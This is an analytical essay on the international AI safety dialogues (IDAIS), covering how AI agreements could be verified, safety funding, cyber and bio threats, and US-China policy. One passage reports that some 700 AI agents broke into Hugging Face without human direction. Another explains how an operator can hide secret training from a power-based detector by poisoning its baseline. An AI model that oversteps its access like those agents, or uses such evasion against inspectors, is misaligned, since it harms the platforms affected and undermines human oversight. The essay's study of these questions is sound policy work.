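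Sensors outside the chip may be a quicker route. A recent experiment suggests that *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) was too pessimistic in arguing that inspectors at a data centre would find no physical trace separating permitted from prohibited computation. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a probe to the power supply of one Nvidia chip and recorded 23.4 hours of current while the chip idled, answered queries or trained a model. Kimpson then fitted a detector to the permitted work only, so that it would flag anything unfamiliar. The detector flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained prohibited training, even when Kimpson disguised the training in five ways. It also caught all 188 episodes of training hidden between stretches of permitted work.

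The method has a serious weakness, because inspectors must first record what permitted work looks like. If the operator secretly trains a model during that recording, the detector learns to accept training and raises no alarm. Adding 18 windows of training to the 340 used to set the alarm level completely hid one kind of secret training. Kimpson also used one chip and a small model, and did not test an operator who adapts to the detector. The detector raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, a data centre with 10,000 chips, each with its own detector, would have more than 1,100 false alarms an hour.

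These methods all concern computers that inspectors know about. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) distinguish between checking declared work and making sure there is no undeclared work. For both tasks, they also rely on whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence. They consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple and ready to use, though their effectiveness depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal those people are. Oddly, the Venice signatories left whistleblowers off their list, even though whistleblowers may be the best available defence against a hidden data centre.

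Small projects are even harder to verify. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites a finding that about half the algorithmic innovations in two well-known models took less computing power to develop than eight H100 chips provide. Scher knows of no way to find every cluster of that size. Verification could therefore one day cover large training runs but miss much of the research that makes the next run more dangerous. Legal rights to inspect may not help much either. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand a short-notice inspection at any facility in any member state, but Scher notes that none has ever done so.

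### Checking a model without seeing it

States have good reasons not to let inspectors in. Anyone who copies a model's weights has the model, and a rival's inspection team would be an obvious place to put a spy. Brundage and colleagues report that at least two frontier companies have had research secrets stolen.

Dong replies that modern cryptography can already prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing a model's weights or data. Experts could then agree on tests and check the results while the owners keep that information secret.

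*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) presents a working prototype that uses a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer whose contents even the machine's owner cannot read. The developer sends in the encrypted model weights and the auditor sends in the encrypted test questions, so neither sees the other's secrets. The enclave runs the test and releases only the score, with a digital signature tying it to that exact model and test. Users can later check that they are using the model the auditor tested.

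The prototype ran a compressed version of a small Meta model. Running the model this way cost 21.7 times as much as running the uncompressed model on an ordinary AI chip, and was about 100 times slower. Schnabl and colleagues expect that newer chips could reduce the overhead to about five times. Brundage and colleagues mention trials of a similar system with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, but these trials involved only small systems that were not in commercial use.

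Zero-knowledge proofs show mathematically that a computation ran correctly, without exposing what went into it, and they don't require special hardware. But producing them still takes too much computation for models with tens of billions of parameters, according to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026). Dong's use of "already" is therefore accurate for small models, but not for the frontier models that states most want to check.

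The cost will probably fall, but trust in the hardware is a harder problem. Everyone who relies on an enclave has to trust its manufacturer, which was Amazon in the prototype. Neither the Chinese nor the American government is likely to accept a signature from the other country's company as proof. The two sides could run the same test on both kinds of hardware and each trust the result from its own, but then a flaw in either enclave could leak the weights. Even a perfect enclave would only prove that one model got one score. It could not rule out a second, secret model, or show that a model that passed the test was not hiding something.

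So privacy-preserving checks are a good answer to the worry about secrets, but they don't solve the other problems of verification. The dialogues' organisers seem similarly cautious. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a Safe AI Forum paper by Chinese and Western authors, concludes that the available mechanisms vary in maturity and need more testing before governments can settle on practical arrangements.

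### The demand for a third

The signatories at Ditchley Park called on leading developers to spend at least one third of their AI research and development budgets on safety, according to the Center for Human-Compatible AI. They also wanted governments to fund academic and non-profit research on AI safety and governance in at least the same proportion. They repeated the one-third request in Beijing. In Venice they asked instead for global funds for safety and verification research that would grow to "a significant fraction" of the world's spending on AI research and development.

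The new wording is vaguer, and nobody could prove that a government had fallen short of it. But it also changes who controls the money. A developer can spend a third of its budget on its own priorities, whereas the Venice funds would pay for independent research, including ways of checking developers' claims. A company has little reason to fund research into checking its own claims.

There seems to be no sound public estimate of how much developers spend on safety, so it is impossible to say how far they are from the target of a third. Part of the difficulty is deciding what to count. Training a model to follow instructions makes it both safer and easier to sell, and a company that counted all such work could get much closer to the target without changing anything. The signatories did not define safety spending, so a developer could choose the definition that suited it. The cost of audits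 is not an obstacle. Brundage and colleagues roughly estimate that even the most demanding kind would cost several million dollars a year. The industry's investments in 2026 are on course to exceed the GDP of a top-30 economy, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

### London and the threat from non-state actors

The London statement of April 2026 is narrower and more urgent. It focuses on the use of cyberattacks and biological weapons by non-state actors, such as criminals and terrorists. The signatories argued that AI lets less skilled people cause harm and increases the harm that anyone can cause. This focus makes verification less of an obstacle, because a government that tests models for these dangers protects its own hospitals and power stations whether or not its rivals do the same.

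In the text published by Tsinghua University, the signatories ask leading AI countries to develop their own capacity to test models for cyber and biological dangers, so that developers do not make the important judgements alone. They also want governments and developers to agree on levels of cyber capability that would trigger testing and a delayed release, and to write them into a "legal compact" because they think voluntary promises are not enough. As in Venice, they set no thresholds. They also do not say how long a delay might last or which governments would join the compact.

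During the delay, trusted defenders would get early access to find and repair flaws. Developers would control later access to the most dangerous models, for example by verifying users' identities. Anthropic took a similar approach that month with its Mythos model, offering it first to selected institutions and releasing it more widely after adding safeguards. Dong objects that such access depends more on geopolitical camps than on safety records. The American government then blocked foreign nationals from using two later Anthropic models, according to The Decoder's *Five Eyes intelligence alliance says frontier AI models could reshape offensive cyber*. Under such rules, a Chinese hospital would have to wait, even though it needs to repair its software as much as an American hospital does.

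The statement's signatories consider a delay especially important for models with downloadable weights, because nobody can undo their release. They also want developers to remove dangerous biological knowledge from these models' training data. A model that never learned how to enhance a virus is harder to misuse than one that knows how but refuses to explain, because users can train the refusal away. The signatories concede that filtering the data will only slow the spread of such knowledge.

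They also want companies that make synthetic DNA to be required to screen orders for dangerous sequences before filling them. This is one of the most practical proposals in any of the statements, because it works regardless of which AI model an attacker used and does not require inspecting AI developers.

The statement's numbers are less careful. The English version ends with a warning that trillions of dollars and millions of lives are at stake, while the official Chinese translation has hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives. Neither version includes a calculation, so both sets of figures are probably rhetorical.

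### Has the forecast come true?

The London signatories also predicted that non-state actors "with minimal capacity" would gain certain state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year (by April 2027). They expected some damage.

In June 2026 the signals intelligence agencies of the Five Eyes countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) issued a rare joint warning that AI would transform cyberattack and defence. "The timeline is not years, it is months," they wrote, according to The Decoder. The agencies presumably know more than academics about what attackers can do, so their agreement on the pace deserves some weight. But the warning was a forecast about attack and defence in general, so it cannot show that small groups had acquired a state's abilities.

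Events since then point the same way. The Paris Peace Forum (2026) reported in July that criminal and state-linked groups were trying to use AI models to carry out attacks from start to finish. That month's *Singapore Consensus* recorded steep growth in AI-enabled cyberattacks and estimated that models with downloadable weights were three to twelve months behind the frontier. If that lag holds for hacking, a model as capable as Mythos would become available for anyone to download between July 2026 and April 2027, almost exactly the period of the forecast. Uren (2026) had already concluded in June, in *Open weight models make the Mythos debate moot*, that it was no longer possible to keep such abilities out of the wrong hands.

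The part of the forecast about access has therefore probably come true, or will by April. It was also hard to get wrong, because the signatories did not say which state-level capabilities they meant. The evidence of harm is weaker. As of early December 2026, no group with few resources has been widely reported to have used AI to shut down a power grid or a water supply, the kind of attack the signatories feared. Defenders may have fixed enough flaws in time, or attackers may still need skills that the models do not supply. Such an attack may also have happened without the victim disclosing it.

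## The case for the dialogues, the objections and the evidence of influence

The case for the dialogues rests on four premises. The first is that an AI catastrophe would harm every country. A criminal group with a state's hacking abilities, for example, would threaten Chinese hospitals as much as American ones. The others are that rivals can share safety work without strengthening each other, that scientists can agree where governments cannot, and that their agreements reach policymakers. The last premise is the hardest to show, and without it the meetings would achieve little beyond good discussion.

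### Is AI safety a global public good?

The signatories in Venice called AI safety a global public good. Economists use that term for something, such as the ozone layer, that nobody can keep a country from enjoying and that one country can use without leaving less for the others.

Some parts of AI safety pass this test and others fail. Avoiding a worldwide catastrophe passes, because preventing a pandemic, for example, protects every country. Published safety research also passes, at least for countries with the experts and computers to use it. Unpublished research fails because its owner can keep it from everyone else. Many practical safeguards also fail, such as early access to Anthropic's Mythos model, which only selected institutions received.

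The label matters because countries acting alone tend to supply too little of a public good. Suppose a safety measure costs one country $100 million and saves each of ten countries, including that one, $30 million in expected losses. The ten save $300 million in total, but the country that pays loses $70 million, so it waits for someone else to act. In general, if a measure costs *c* and is worth *b* to each of *n* countries, the group gains when *nb* > *c*, but no country will pay alone unless *b* > *c*. An agreement to split the cost would solve this.

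Splitting the cost of safety helps less when a single careless developer could cause the catastrophe, because the risk then depends mostly on the least careful developer, and extra spending by the others does little to reduce it. This is a good reason to include both China and the United States in the talks, but it also means that one participant's refusal can undo everyone else's work.

Countries can also face the same danger but disagree about whether it is the worst one. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for a slowdown on safety grounds. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that he also wrote in the essay that a Chinese lead in AI "would pose grave danger". A government that fears its rival's victory more than an accident will accept a higher risk of accidents.

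Supporters of international limits reply that enemies have cooperated before. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a campaign launched in September 2025, points out that states negotiated the nuclear non-proliferation treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention during the Cold War. This is a fair reply, though the Soviet Union secretly violated the biological weapons treaty for years. The first premise is sound about who would suffer, but it doesn't establish how much a government would give up to prevent the harm.

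### Sharing safety work with a rival

Some safety work, such as training models to follow instructions, also improves products. Other safety work could help attackers, since a good test of whether a model can break into a power grid contains hints about how to do it.

*Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former American officials argue that official talks offer Washington valuable insight into Beijing's advances and vulnerabilities. That is a sensible argument for American participation, but it also gives Chinese officials some reason for caution, because each side will want to say less the more it expects the other to learn.

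The best reply is that governments can choose carefully what to share. Lim and Kok report that Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy suggests points of contact, a common way to classify incidents, and emergency procedures. None of these would help anyone train a model. Governments could also exchange testing methods while keeping the results and the most dangerous questions secret.

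Rivals also have easier ways to acquire capabilities. On 8 September 2026, three American agencies accused six Chinese firms, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of copying American models through distillation, or training a model on another model's output. China called the accusation groundless. If the agencies are right, Chinese developers can learn far more by querying American products than by attending a two-day meeting about safety. The second premise probably holds for incident alerts and general testing methods but is doubtful for detailed research on cyberattacks or biology.

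### Can scientists agree where governments cannot?

The record favours the dialogues here. The official AI talks of May 2024 produced no decisions or joint statement, according to China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024). More than two years then passed without another round, according to Xiao's *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026). During that gap, IDAIS participants agreed on three statements, in Venice, Shanghai and London. Kimmel, a former American diplomat, writes in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* that earlier official efforts turned into airings of grievances or collapsed over unrelated issues.

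Scientists can agree more easily than ministers partly because they give up less. They can carry on working as before, without having to defend a limit on AI to companies and generals. Their shared wording is useful to negotiators, but it does not commit governments to anything. The organisers also choose whom to invite, and people who doubt that AI could cause a catastrophe have little reason to come. Few people from leading Western developers have signed the statements, so the statements do not show that the industry would accept them.

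Chinese participants also work under political limits. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) explains that university presidents in China are generally Communist Party officials and that research priorities follow national goals. A Chinese professor is therefore unlikely to sign a text that the leadership strongly dislikes.

The same closeness to the state helps if the aim is influence. Singer and colleagues note that academics in China are often a main channel for policy ideas and advise senior leaders. The Chinese signatories also give their warnings at home. At a Shanghai conference in July 2024, Andrew Yao said, "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated." Saying this in China would be odd if the concern were only for show.

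Another suspicion is that safety talks are a way to slow a rival. Kimmel cites an opinion piece in Chinese state media that accused the United States, though not IDAIS, of conflating AI safety with a geopolitical blockade. Still, the London proposal to delay dangerous models with downloadable weights would heavily burden Chinese developers, who often make their models' weights downloadable. Chinese scientists signed the proposal, so they evidently did not see it as an attempt to slow China.

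*International AI safety dialogues*, a guide from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy written shortly before the 2023 summit in Britain, recommends that organisers avoid bias for or against either country and look for non-partisan funding. IDAIS has held two of its five meetings in China, but the known grants all come from American foundations. A Chinese or European funder would make an accusation of bias harder to sustain, though the American funding is not itself evidence of bias.

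The complaint that track-two dialogue is "merely talking" is common enough that the Center for International Security and Strategy put it to Chinese experts in a podcast. They also discussed the value of shared terminology, which is a modest but real benefit because two governments cannot report "loss of control" incidents to each other if they mean different things by the phrase. Most of these critics are writing about US–China talks in general, but DailyAI's "wish list" remark was aimed at an IDAIS statement.

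### Do the statements reach decision-makers?

The strongest evidence that the dialogues influenced policy is direct citation, where someone refers to a statement from the dialogues while making or debating policy. A signatory who also advises a government is weaker evidence, because that person may have held the same views before the dialogues. Similarity alone between a statement and a policy is the weakest evidence, since both could be responses to the same events.

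The clearest citation came at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, two months after the Beijing meeting. Brian Tse of Concordia AI told the ministers' session that "a recent dialogue in Beijing" had reached consensus on five red lines, according to Concordia AI's published transcript. Tse also proposed continuous testing for early warnings and agreed responses when a model crosses a threshold. Tse represented one of ten invited academic and civil society organisations, not a government, so the speech shows that the red lines reached ministers but not that any government agreed with them.

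The Global Call for AI Red Lines also cites the Beijing statement. One of its examples is a ban on systems that can replicate or significantly improve themselves without "explicit human authorization". This is close to the Beijing wording but drops "assistance", the word that made the original line ambiguous. The citation is not fully independent, because all four IDAIS conveners signed the Call, as did Xue Lan, Zeng Yi, Gillian Hadfield and Mary Robinson. Still, the idea has moved from a small meeting to a campaign with more than 300 prominent supporters, some of whom attended that meeting.

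The Call asked governments for an international agreement on red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. In its first six months, the campaign held six workshops and engaged diplomats from more than twenty countries. As of early December 2026, governments had not reached such an agreement, and they will almost certainly miss the deadline. The organisers had also suggested a more modest goal for the same date, a UN resolution or a joint ministerial statement that would open negotiations.

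Ya-Qin Zhang makes the boldest claim, saying in *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*, the organisers' release about Venice, that many governments, "including China", have used the statements as a reference for policies and regulations. Zhang may well know things that outsiders do not, but helped convene the series and so has an interest in its success. Zhang also named no policy, official or country other than China. Without a Chinese regulation or briefing paper that cites a statement, which would be the best evidence, the claim rests on Zhang's word.

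Contact with Chinese officials is easier to show, since some of them heard the red lines directly from the scientists in Beijing in 2024. In July 2025, the month of the Shanghai dialogue, Geoffrey Hinton met Chen Jining, a member of the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making group of about two dozen people. This was remarkable access for a foreign scientist, but Hinton would probably have had such a meeting without IDAIS, because he is a Nobel laureate and was also in Shanghai for its large AI conference.

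### China's AI safety association

The strongest evidence from overlap in participants comes from the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which describes itself as China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. It began work in February 2025 at a summit in Paris. Singer and colleagues profile four notable figures who helped build it: Yao, Xue Lan, Fu Ying and Zeng Yi. All four have signed IDAIS statements. The Beijing Academy of AI and Shanghai AI Laboratory, which belong to the association, have also each co-hosted a dialogue, and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute co-hosted both the association's launch and the Shanghai dialogue.

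Most of these people were worried about AI long before 2023. Fu led work on a set of AI principles in 2019, and in 2021 a government advisory body chaired by Xue called for AI to remain under human control at all times. Singer and colleagues trace the association mainly to the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park and the British and American institutes announced there. They mention the first IDAIS statement as one of several international contacts that helped make the subject respectable in China. That seems about right, and the dialogues probably gave an existing group more contacts and standing.

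The association's own influence was also limited in mid-2025, when Singer and colleagues studied it. It mainly represented China abroad, and there was little sign that it would test Chinese models the way the British and American institutes test models from their own countries. Singer and colleagues suspected that Beijing backed it largely to gain a voice in global discussions. They also saw signs in a speech by Xi Jinping that its members might be influencing the leadership. So even if IDAIS had led directly to CnAISDA, that would not show that any Chinese developer had changed its behaviour.

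Similarity between the dialogues' statements and later policy is even weaker evidence of influence. In July 2024, four months after the Beijing dialogue, the Communist Party's leadership set a goal of creating a system to supervise AI safety. The official explanation mentioned jobs, privacy and the norms of international relations, none of which is among the Beijing red lines. Influence may even have run the other way. Also in July 2024, a paper by several Chinese institutions, with Xue as lead drafter, described AI safety as a global public good. Two months later, Xue joined the Venice meeting, whose signatories adopted the same phrase.

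### What Trump and Xi agreed in 2026

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start an official AI dialogue, and formally established it at the White House in September. The two governments would use it to exchange views on risks and benefits, according to both their announcements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). They also agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. The White House wrote "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term, where the Chinese government wrote "AI".

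Neither side promised to slow down. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

| Request in an IDAIS statement | Official result by early December 2026 | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting and contingency plans (Venice) | A channel for the governments to alert each other | Close in purpose, but with no announced duty on developers |
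| Testing, with delayed release of dangerous models (London) | A plan to exchange testing practices | Partial, with no thresholds or delays |
| An international body to coordinate standards and verification (Shanghai) | A dialogue between two governments | Weak |
| Red lines for AI systems (Beijing, Shanghai) | A pledge to keep humans involved in major military actions | Different subject |
| At least a third of AI research budgets for safety (Oxford, Beijing) | Nothing announced | None |

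Both governments said the next exchange would take place in November, and the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, expected to advance the dialogue at the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen. The presidents met on 19 November, but it is unclear whether officials also held a separate session of the AI dialogue. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent described a pledge on military AI but did not mention an exchange of testing methods or progress on the incident channel. Officials may have met without announcing it.

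Bessent said the presidents agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. Neither side has explained how this will work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). The word "major" is as open to interpretation as "unduly" and "substantially" in the Beijing red lines. At the same meeting, Trump rejected global regulation of AI, while Xi called for keeping the technology under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Xi's position is closer to that of the IDAIS signatories, but Chinese policy documents had used similar language since 2021.

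The incident channel is the closest match, but it may be of little use in a crisis. Lim and Kok recall that American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999, after American planes accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. They also note that the proposed system does not include companies, although a company will often be the first to know that its model has escaped control.

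### Other explanations for the talks

The governments had plenty of reasons to talk that had nothing to do with IDAIS. Bessent hoped for common protocols on runaway AI agents and non-state actors, according to *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談* (*Hong Kong Economic Journal*, 2026). These were also the main concerns of the Shanghai and London statements, but in the same interview Bessent discussed a recent attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Some 700 OpenAI agents had broken into it in July without human direction. That attack was reason enough to worry about runaway agents, even without a consensus statement.

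The timing of the London statement has a similar problem. The signatories warned about non-state actors in April 2026. In May, an American official quoted in Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* described the planned talks as a way to keep advanced models away from such actors. A month is very little time for a scientists' statement to change the policy of two governments. Anthropic had introduced Mythos in April, and Geopolitechs had already asked whether that model was restarting the talks. Mythos could easily explain why both the scientists and the governments felt a sense of urgency.

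Ordinary diplomacy also produced much of the official contact on AI. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that Chinese and American teams discussed AI in September 2026, during trade consultations led by Bessent and He Lifeng, China's vice-premier for economic affairs. The earlier official round, in May 2024, followed months of preparation and a commitment by Joe Biden and Xi in November 2023. The first IDAIS statement appeared only about two weeks before that commitment, too late to have much effect on it.

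IDAIS was also one of many unofficial channels. *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance* notes that the number of track-two dialogues has increased since 2023. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, made a track-two visit in April 2026, a month before the presidents agreed to start official talks. Chinese scholars were also publicly pressing for official talks. Concordia AI reports that Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called at Davos in January for the official AI dialogue to resume.

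The Brookings Institution in Washington is a more plausible source of the military pledge than IDAIS. Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy has long held talks on AI and national security with American think tanks, including Brookings. The subject of those talks is much closer to the pledge than the Beijing red lines are, since none of the red lines requires a human to approve a military strike. But the influence of the two series is hard to separate, because Fu Ying leads the Tsinghua centre and has signed three IDAIS statements. An idea that Fu passed to Chinese officials could have come from either series, or from her own work on AI since 2019.
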